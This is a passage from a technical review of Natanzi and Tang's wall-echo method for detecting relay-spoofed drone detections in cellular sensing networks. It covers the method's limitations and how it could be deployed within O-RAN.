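The relays in the main test stood well short of the position they were faking. When Natanzi and Tang moved a relay close to that position, its wall echo nearly coincided with the one a real drone would produce. Both checks then accepted replays, and the probe accepted almost all of them. A relay that changes its behaviour between transmissions can defeat the probe, and the passive check resists it only in the few places with a guarantee. Neither check protects against several cooperating relays, a relay with several antennas, or an RIS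 that shapes its own reflections.

The check can also reject real drones. It assumes that an object reflects about equally towards the base station and towards the wall, but a real drone's reflection varies with the viewing angle. When the simulated target reflected four times as strongly towards the wall as the twin assumed, the standard rule rejected every real target. Dropping the upper limit on the score solved this and let through no additional replays. The simulation used a motionless target at the height of the base station's antenna, in a street with two parallel walls and no other users. Natanzi and Tang did not test a twin that lacks a new building, which is a more serious problem than a wall slightly out of place.

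Many drones would also fly where there may be no suitable wall, such as over a harbour or above the rooftops. The program then reports that it cannot observe a wall echo. An operator could not treat every detection without a wall echo as false, because some would be real drones in open areas.

Natanzi and Tang do not discuss O-RAN, but the input their method needs affects where a network should run such a check. Their program needs a map of received energy by angle and delay, which the distributed unit can calculate but a short list of detections does not include. A dApp could run the check there and pass on the result, perhaps in the confidence level that Baena and colleagues' proposed sensing report includes. A probe takes 1.2 milliseconds of radio time, which would fit easily into the near-real-time RIC's loop, though this figure excludes the time to calculate the prediction.

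The wall check starts from a detection, so it cannot reveal a real drone that a strong false signal has hidden. To catch this, a network would need another receiver that the false signal does not reach, or a warning from the data link that something has disturbed the signal.
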